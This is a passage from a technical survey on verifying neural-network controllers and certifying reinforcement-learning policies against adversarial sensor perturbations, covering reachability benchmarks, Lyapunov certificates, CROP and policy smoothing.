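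All four tools proved it. CORA took 3.2 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.9, JuliaReach 0.5 and immrax 0.12. But immrax assumes that the network updates its command continuously rather than ten times a second, so it verified a slightly different system. This difference can change the result. On a pendulum benchmark, immrax found a violation of a property that the other three tools proved.

The cruise-control property is also easy to satisfy, so the benchmark is a better test of the tools than of the controller. If the following car held its speed, the distance after five seconds would be about 67 metres in the worst case, and the required distance is 52. To violate the property, the network would have to accelerate the car at roughly 0.9 metres per second squared throughout.

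Other benchmarks are much harder for the tools. These are the times to a proof:

| Benchmark | State components | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Drone climbing to a set height | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
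| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Not proved | No result reported | Not proved |

The two navigation networks have the same size and task, but CORA proved one safe about 180 times faster than the other because that network was trained on sets of states instead of single points. For the drone, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 parts, and JuliaReach succeeded only after the range of each starting position and velocity was reduced to a hundredth of its original width. The docking problem has only four state components, but its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target, and no tool has solved it for the full starting set.

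Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems is essentially the same as in 2025, and that no controller has more than a thousand neurons or 12 inputs. All the benchmarks give the network exact measurements, so the proofs cover uncertain starting states and, in a few cases, small disturbances or a pilot's choices, but not adversarial sensor error. The tools could include such an error the way the lane example does, if someone supplied a bound on it.

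### There is no equation for a camera

The cruise-control network receives distances and speeds, which follow directly from the state. A camera-based controller receives an image, so the tool would need a description of every image the camera might take from each state. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), no established method describes that range mathematically. Researchers have used a generative model as a substitute.

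Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to the taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They collected 10,000 simulated runway images of 8 by 16 pixels and trained a generator to produce such an image from four numbers. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. The other two are latent variables, which account for differences between images taken from the same position and heading, such as whether a centreline dash is visible.

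Joining the generator to the controller, as in the fog example, gives a single network with 4 inputs where the controller alone has 128. The verification then goes as follows:

1. Divide the states into 16,384 cells, each 17 centimetres wide and covering about half a degree of heading.
2. For each cell, use branch and bound to find the smallest and largest steering commands over all the states in the cell and all values of the latent variables.
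3. Work out which cells the aircraft could enter next.
4. Mark every cell from which some chain of such moves leads off the runway.

The unmarked cells are safe, and they include every position on the runway, provided that the heading error is reasonably small. A forward calculation also showed that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10° reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. Because step 2 considers all the latent values each time, the proof holds even if the generator produces its worst possible image at every step.

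The proof doesn't hold for images that the generator can't produce. Katz, Corso and colleagues measured this gap by finding the closest generated image to each training image. The worst match had a runway edge at a slightly wrong angle. This measurement can help choose between generators, but the proof doesn't account for the gap. The training images also came from a single 200-metre stretch of runway, and the researchers excluded the outer values of the latent variables, where the generator often produced artefacts.

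The images left out include those altered by an attacker. Rober and colleagues steered a taxiing aircraft off the runway with an attack whose ℓ2 norm was at most 0.24, about a quarter of what it takes to turn one pixel from black to white. A generator can therefore match real images closely and still leave out images that make the controller fail. Adding a pixel perturbation between the generator and the controller would cover these attacks, but the tool would then have 128 more inputs to handle. Katz, Corso and colleagues leave that combination to future work.

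### Working with the worst possible error

A designer can also leave the image out of the calculation and assume only that the state estimate is wrong by at most a certain amount. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, build on the value function from the discussion of safety filters. Here the controller is already fixed, so only its opponent in the game still has a choice, and it chooses the estimate error e. In discrete steps and without other disturbances, the equation becomes

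V(x) = min(c(x), min over errors of V(x⁺)),

where c(x) is again the safety distance and x⁺ is the next state when the controller acts on x + e. If V(x) is positive, no sequence of errors within the bound can make the vehicle unsafe during the period considered.

Random simulations can miss the worst case, so it has to be calculated separately. The overshooting car from the discussion of estimate errors is an example. Its position follows s⁺ = s − 1.5(s + e). If e is at most 0.4 metres in either direction and the lane edge is 1 metre from the centre, an attacker who applies the largest error and reverses it at every step moves the car from the centre to 0.6 metres on one side, then 0.9 on the other, then 1.05 on the first, which is outside the lane. With uniformly random errors, only about one run in 5,000 would leave the lane within three steps. In a test with a simulated rover, Lin, Pinto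 and Bansal ran 10,000 random trajectories from each starting state and still missed many of the unsafe states that their method identified.

The main difficulty is finding the worst error for a complicated controller. For simple controllers, a formula gives it. For a neural network, α,β-CROWN bounds the command over all estimates near the true state, and the opponent may then choose any command within those bounds. This may be too pessimistic, but it doesn't exclude any dangerous command the network could give.

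#### How much error can the aircraft tolerate?

In Lin, Pinto and Bansal's taxiing example, the aircraft starts on the centreline and has to stay on the runway for 20 seconds. They measured the estimator's errors on test images and could prove the aircraft safe with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of them. At 99.7% the original controller failed, but other steering gains passed. A controller that reacted too strongly to the sideways position made the aircraft overcorrect, while one that reacted too strongly to the heading let it drift off the runway with its estimated heading still aligned with the centreline.

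The bounds cover the error on 99.68% of images, but a 20-second run at ten images a second uses 200 images. If the errors were independent, about 47% of runs would include at least one error beyond the bounds. The proof does not apply to those runs, although a single large error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway.

The method covers adversarial sensor error if the bound adds the largest shift an attacker can cause to the error on clean images. The taxiing bounds omit this shift because they come from unattacked images, and the original controller can tolerate almost no additional error. Rober and colleagues argue that unknown attacks are hard to account for before deployment, and that the simplified loop this method needs is hard to obtain for complicated control software. A design-time bound also has to hold for the most vulnerable image at each state, while a run-time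 filter only needs a bound for the image it has just received.

#### Compared with pushing sets forward

Lin, Pinto and Bansal also compared their method with NNV, a tool that propagates sets. In the test, a rover had to avoid a round obstacle although its estimated position could be wrong by 0.5 metres in each direction and its heading by 0.1 radians. Both methods computed the set of states from which a collision was possible. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while their method took under half a minute on a graphics processor.

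The growing ratio is good evidence of the wrapping effect, since the new method stores values on a fixed grid and never encloses a set in a box. But NNV drew a new box around its set at every step, which makes the effect severe. CORA or CROWN-Reach might have come closer to the new method. The grid values are also only approximate between points, whereas tools that propagate sets can enclose their own numerical errors. As with safety filters, the size of the grid limits the method to a few state components, probably fewer than the six in the cruise-control benchmark.

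### Proofs without a time limit

Reachability proofs usually cover a fixed period, such as the five seconds of the cruise-control benchmark. A Lyapunov function can prove that a vehicle returns to its goal and stays there indefinitely. The function V (not the value function above) is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and at every step it has to satisfy

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x)

for some constant κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V falls by at least 10% per step, so it drops to a tenth of its starting value within 22 steps.

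The condition seldom holds for every possible state, so the designer looks for a region in which it does. This region must also be invariant, meaning that a vehicle inside it never leaves. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, choose a box of states and a threshold ρ, and verify that every state in the box meets one of two conditions:

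- V falls by the required share and the next state is still in the box.
- V is at least ρ.

The certified region consists of the states in the box where V is below ρ. From any of these states, V falls and the vehicle stays in the box, so it stays in the region. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, and also required ρ to be small enough that every state with V below ρ lay in the box. In a simple example from the paper, the state's two components each shrink by 10% per step, V is the squared distance from the goal, and the box is a square. The earlier approach certifies the largest circle in the square, while the new one certifies the whole square, which is 27% larger.

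α,β-CROWN checks the two conditions by branch and bound. This is hardest near the goal, where V and its decrease both approach zero and even a slightly loose bound fails. The drone benchmark in VNN-COMP is a problem of this kind.

#### Training the controller and its certificate together

A controller that works well in simulation may have no Lyapunov function that a verifier can confirm, so researchers train the controller and the function together. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, used an exact solver in the training loop. It either certified the decrease condition or returned states that violated it, and training continued on those states. Yang, Dai and colleagues replaced the solver with PGD, which takes far less computation, and ran the verifier only after training. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*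 (2024) brings verification back into training in a form that needs less computation. It trains on bounds instead of individual violations, as certified training for image classifiers does, and splits the box of states to tighten those bounds.

For the networks that Yang, Dai and colleagues trained, verification took these times:

| System | Measurements | Dimensions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Full state | 2 | 33 seconds |
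| Car following a path | Full state | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Pendulum | Angle only | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Drone in a vertical plane | Full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Drone in a vertical plane | Six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 hours |

For the path-following car and the pendulum with full measurements, the certified region contained all the regions from the earlier methods in the comparison. The pendulum with only angle measurements was also demanding because its motor could produce only a third of gravity's maximum torque. For the drones, the older condition already failed during training, when PGD kept finding violations.

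#### When the measurements are wrong

The systems in the table with partial measurements need an observer, a network that estimates the full state from the measurements over time. The estimation error becomes part of the state that V takes as input, which is why these systems have more dimensions. The certificate does not cover sensor attacks, because Yang, Dai and colleagues assume that only the starting conditions are uncertain. The estimate may be wrong at first, but the error provably dies out because every later measurement is exact. An attacker who alters each new measurement can keep the error from disappearing. The method also avoids the problem of modelling a camera, because the lidar readings follow from the drone's height and angle by a simple formula.

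A modified condition can allow for attacks. Let γ be the most that an attacker can add to V in one step, so that

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + γ.

V is no longer guaranteed to reach zero, but it falls towards γ/κ or below. The region where V is below ρ remains invariant if γ is at most κρ, provided that the attack can't push the vehicle out of the box. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, this means the attack can add at most 0.1 to V per step. In the one-line steering loop with Tk = 0.1, V can be the car's distance from the lane centre. An estimate error of at most e then adds at most 0.1e to V per step, so the condition gives the same final limit as before, e.

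A verifier could check this condition by treating the measurement errors as extra inputs. For the lidar drone, an independent error on each of the six rays would raise the number of inputs from 8 to 14. Halving each input's range once would give 16,384 boxes instead of 256, and the problem already took 8.9 hours with 8 inputs.

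## Learned policies attacked at every time step

A reachability proof needs equations for the vehicle's motion, but engineers can build a controller without writing any. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Its policy is the rule that gives an action for each observation. After each step the network receives a reward, a number the designer defines to measure how well the task is going, and it is trained to maximize the total. An action's value is the total reward expected from taking it now and acting well afterwards. In the simplest systems, the network outputs a value for every available action, and the policy takes the one with the highest.

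The attacker may alter the observation at every step.

### Taking the action with the best worst case

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a defence to a trained network. If an attacker can shift the observed state by up to ε, the defence uses linear bounds to find a lower limit on each action's value over every state within ε of the observed one, then takes the action with the highest limit.

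Suppose a robot sees a pedestrian near its path, and the observed position may be wrong by 0.3 metres. The value of going straight falls by 1 for each metre that the pedestrian is closer to the path than observed, and the value of swerving falls by only 0.2:

| Action | Value at the observed position | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
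| Swerve | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The ordinary policy goes straight, while the defended one swerves because 0.44 is more than 0.30. If the pedestrian is really 0.3 metres closer, going straight loses 0.14 compared with swerving. If the observation was accurate, swerving loses 0.10 compared with going straight. An ordinary verifier could only report that the best action is uncertain, which isn't enough for the robot to choose one.

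In the main test, a simulated robot moved at 1 metre per second and chose among 11 changes of heading, up to 30° either way. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 if it never arrived. The attacker could alter only the robot's observation of a pedestrian's position. Under the ordinary policy, larger attacks caused many more collisions, and the defence reduced them. The average reward rose as the defence's error allowance increased to about 0.1 metres, but dropped sharply above 0.2 metres. In one example with an allowance of 2 metres, the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. Linear bounds become loose over such large sets of possible positions, and a very cautious robot also ends up in states unlike those it trained on.

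The defence is fast enough for real-time use with a small network. Each decision took 1.85 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.30 milliseconds without the bounds. Tighter bounds would have made little difference for errors below 0.1, since a slower method that computes them chose the same action more than 99% of the time.

In a second task, cartpole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart and receives a reward of 1 for each step, up to 200. An attack cut the ordinary policy's reward from 200 to 105, and the defence restored it to 200. However, the attacks in both tasks were designed to mislead the ordinary policy, so an attacker who knew about the defence might have done more damage.

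### What the certificate of solution quality covers

The defence also outputs a certificate, which is the highest upper limit on any action's value minus the lower limit on the chosen action's value. In the example it is 0.90 − 0.44 = 0.46, so whatever the true state is, swerving is worth at most 0.46 less than the best action in that state. The actual worst loss is smaller, at 0.34, because the two limits come from different positions of the pedestrian.

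These values are the network's estimates. Everett and colleagues assume that the estimates equal the true values after training, but acknowledge that in practice they won't match exactly. If each estimate may be wrong by up to α, the certificate has to grow by 2α.

The certificate also covers only one decision. An action's value assumes that the robot will choose well from then on, but the attacker can interfere with those choices too. The losses may add up, so if the certificate for each of 100 steps is 0.46, the bound on the total loss is 46. That bound guarantees nothing, because the robot can never earn more than 1.

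### The same action, enough reward or no collision

A certificate for a learned policy may guarantee any of the following:

- At a given step, no perturbation within the budget changes the action.
- The total reward for a run stays above a stated number.
- The vehicle never enters an unsafe state.

If the environment is deterministic and a program certifies the action at every step of a run, the attack has no effect on that run. The reward and the vehicle's safety are the same as they would be without the attack. This argument fails if any step is uncertified, even one where a wrong action would do no harm.

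A guaranteed average reward doesn't rule out collisions. If the pedestrian rewards are 1 for a run with no collision and −0.25 for a run with one, an average of at least 0.9 still allows a collision in 8% of runs, because 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.9. A designer who lacks the equations for a reachability proof can instead define the reward as 1 for a run with no collision and 0 otherwise. A lower bound on the average reward is then a lower bound on the probability of a run with no collision.

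### CROP

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify both actions and rewards. To certify an action, the program averages each action's value over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. Values aren't vote shares, so it clips them to a fixed range and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. If the best action then has an average of q₁ and the runner-up q₂, the action can't change within a radius of

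(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

This is the smoothing formula with average values in place of vote shares. With σ = 0.5 and averages of 0.7 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.19. A wider range of possible values makes the radius smaller for the same averages. If the original values can lie between −1 and 2, the averages become 0.57 and 0.47 after rescaling, and the radius is only 0.06. The program estimates the range from a sample of states. Clipping values that fall outside the estimated range keeps the certificate valid, but only for the policy that uses the clipped values.

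One version of CROP certifies the reward by searching a tree of possible runs. At each state, it computes how large a perturbation is needed to make each alternative action possible, then follows every action that the perturbation budget allows. The guaranteed reward is the lowest total on any branch. This method requires an environment without randomness that the program can replay. As in branch and bound, the number of branches can double at every vulnerable step. The program reduces the work by dropping branches that can't affect the guarantee and reusing results for states it has already explored.

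Wu and colleagues applied CROP to policies from nine training methods. For some of them, the reward guaranteed by the tree search equaled the reward under an actual attack over a wide range of budgets. Certificates were much stronger for Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, than for Pong, a table-tennis game. In Pong, the tree search guaranteed a reward above zero only for small budgets and low noise. The certified radius for Pong also rose and fell in a regular cycle during play, so an attacker would do best to attack when the radius was small.

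In another version, which needs no tree, the policy adds fresh noise to each observation once, and the program treats a whole run of H steps as one long input. A budget of ε per frame allows a total ℓ2 perturbation of up to ε√H. The argument for median smoothing then shows that the median reward under attack is at least the Φ(−ε√H/σ) quantile of the rewards without an attack. With ε = 0.05, σ = 0.5 and 100 steps, that is the 15.9% quantile. This argument assumes that the attacker's perturbations are fixed before the run.

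### An attacker who watches the noise

A real attacker can change the list during the run, because the car's behaviour reveals something about the noise the car has just added. In a simple example with two frames and σ = 1, the car drifts right if the noise in the first frame is positive and left otherwise. It leaves its lane if the noise in the second frame exceeds 1.28 in the direction of the drift. Without an attack, this happens in 10% of runs.

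Suppose the attacker has a total budget of 1. An attacker who chooses the perturbations before the run can raise this figure to at most about 24%. An attacker who first watches which way the car drifts can raise it to 39% by using the whole budget to perturb the second frame in that direction.

The ordinary smoothing proof doesn't cover the second attacker, who moves half of the noisy inputs one way and half the other. The proof requires all of them to move in the same direction by the same amount.

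In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi prove that the guarantee survives. They consider an attacker with a budget B for the whole run, where B² is the sum of the squared ℓ2 norms of the perturbations to each frame. The proof has three steps:

1. For every attacker who chooses perturbations at random, there is one at least as strong who doesn't.
2. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so in the worst case only the length of a perturbation matters. Working backwards from the last frame, the proof can merge each perturbation into the one before it without changing the worst-case probability.
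3. At the end of this process, the whole budget is in the first frame. That attacker has no earlier noise to react to, so the ordinary proof applies.

If a run has some property with probability at least p without an attack, it therefore has that property with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

under any attack within the budget, including one that adapts. In the two-frame example, the car stays in its lane with probability at least Φ(1.28 − 1) = 61%. The attacker who watches the drift reaches this limit exactly. The theorem also repairs the bound from CROP, since an attacker with a budget of ε per frame never exceeds B = ε√H in total.

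The formula also gives a lower bound on the average reward. Suppose every cartpole run lasts at least 100 steps and 95% of runs last all 200. With B = σ, at least Φ(1.64 − 1) = 74% of runs still reach 200 steps under attack, so the average reward is at least 100 + 0.74 × 100 = 174.

Policy smoothing runs the network only once per frame because it adds noise without taking a vote. The designer estimates p beforehand by playing many complete runs (10,000 in the experiments). The certificate therefore describes the average over runs like those in the simulator and gives no radius for the frame the vehicle has just received.

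In cartpole and in a version of Pong that ended after one goal, the guaranteed reward was higher than the reward an unprotected policy earned under a real attack. That attack used its budget only on the frames where a wrong action would reduce the reward most. A similar attack on the smoothed policies did much less damage than the certificates allow. Kumar, Levine and Feizi can't tell whether the bounds are loose or the attack was weak, since it is difficult to attack a policy that adds new noise at every step.

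### A budget for each frame or for the whole run

The two kinds of budget correspond to different attackers. With a budget of 1 for the whole run, the attacker can use all of it on one critical frame or spread it over every frame. An attacker who spreads it evenly over 100 frames can use 0.1 on each, because √(100 × 0.1²) = 1.

In the table, the third column gives the result of spreading a total budget of 1 evenly. The last column supposes that the attacker instead has a budget of 0.1σ for every frame and that 99% of runs succeed without an attack:

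| Steps | Example | Share of a total budget of 1 per frame | Runs guaranteed to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One image | 1 | 98.7% |
| 100 | Pong, one goal | 0.1 | 90.8% |
| 200 | Cartpole | 0.071 | 81.9% |
| 250 | Freeway | 0.063 | 77.2% |
| 999 | Mountain Car, a hill-climbing task | 0.032 | 20.2% |
| 108,000 | One hour of driving | 0.003 | 0% |

At thirty frames a second, the guarantee in the last column drops below 50% after about 18 seconds. To keep the same guarantee for a run four times as long, the designer has to halve the budget per frame or double the noise. CROP's tree search doesn't have this scaling, but its tree grows with the length of the run.

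*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* reports that its certificate was no longer useful for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 goals. The proof assumes nothing about the environment, so the certificate has to hold even where one early perturbation can ruin everything that follows. The proof therefore can't use the fact that, in Pong, very little about the ball and paddles carries over from one goal to the next, so an attacker has to start again each time. Driving is often similar, because a good controller recovers from a disturbance within seconds.

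### Certified rewards since 2025

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses the same budget for the whole run and the same kind of lower bound on the average reward, and trains policies to have a larger certified radius. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that also penalises variation between runs:

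(1/β) ln E[exp(βX)],

where X is the total reward, E is the average over runs and β is negative. If a policy earns 1 in 90% of runs and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.9, but with β = −5 this measure is only 0.45. A certificate for it says more about bad runs than one for the average does.

The experiments used a simulated moon lander, cartpole and a machine that wears out. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds, even for the ordinary average reward, and the advantage was largest at large attack budgets. A possible reason can be seen in the machine task, where a cautious policy makes repairs earlier, so a small error in the observed wear is less likely to change its decision. Too much caution lowered the bounds again, because unnecessary repairs reduced the policy's reward.

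The certificates' derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. For ℓ2 budgets, the merging argument from policy smoothing justifies this, and ℓ1 budgets follow because the ℓ1 norm is never smaller than the ℓ2 norm. But the method is also meant for norms such as ℓ4, where the assumption can understate the attack. For example, perturbations of 0.1 to a single value in each of 100 frames have an ℓ4 norm of 0.32 but an ℓ2 norm of 1. The printed algorithm also applies the exponential after every step instead of once to the total, so if the experiments did the same, they computed a different quantity.

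For the moon lander, the noise level was 0.05 and the budgets went up to 1. By the policy smoothing formula, a budget of 0.3 reduces a success rate of 99% to a guaranteed 0.01%, so for most of this range the bounds can't be much better than the worst possible run. Li and colleagues give the bounds only as curves and don't state how long the runs were, so the budget per frame can't be worked out.

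Smoothing noise can also make a policy perform too poorly to use. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) studies agents that have to find routes without getting in each other's way. Smoothing a trained policy gave an average certified radius of 0.207, within which its action stays the same. But smoothing with σ = 0.10 lowered the success rate without an attack to about 65% for every policy compared. The paper therefore recommends deploying the policy without smoothing, which leaves it without a certificate, and uses the smoothed policy's certificate only to check how smooth training has made the original.
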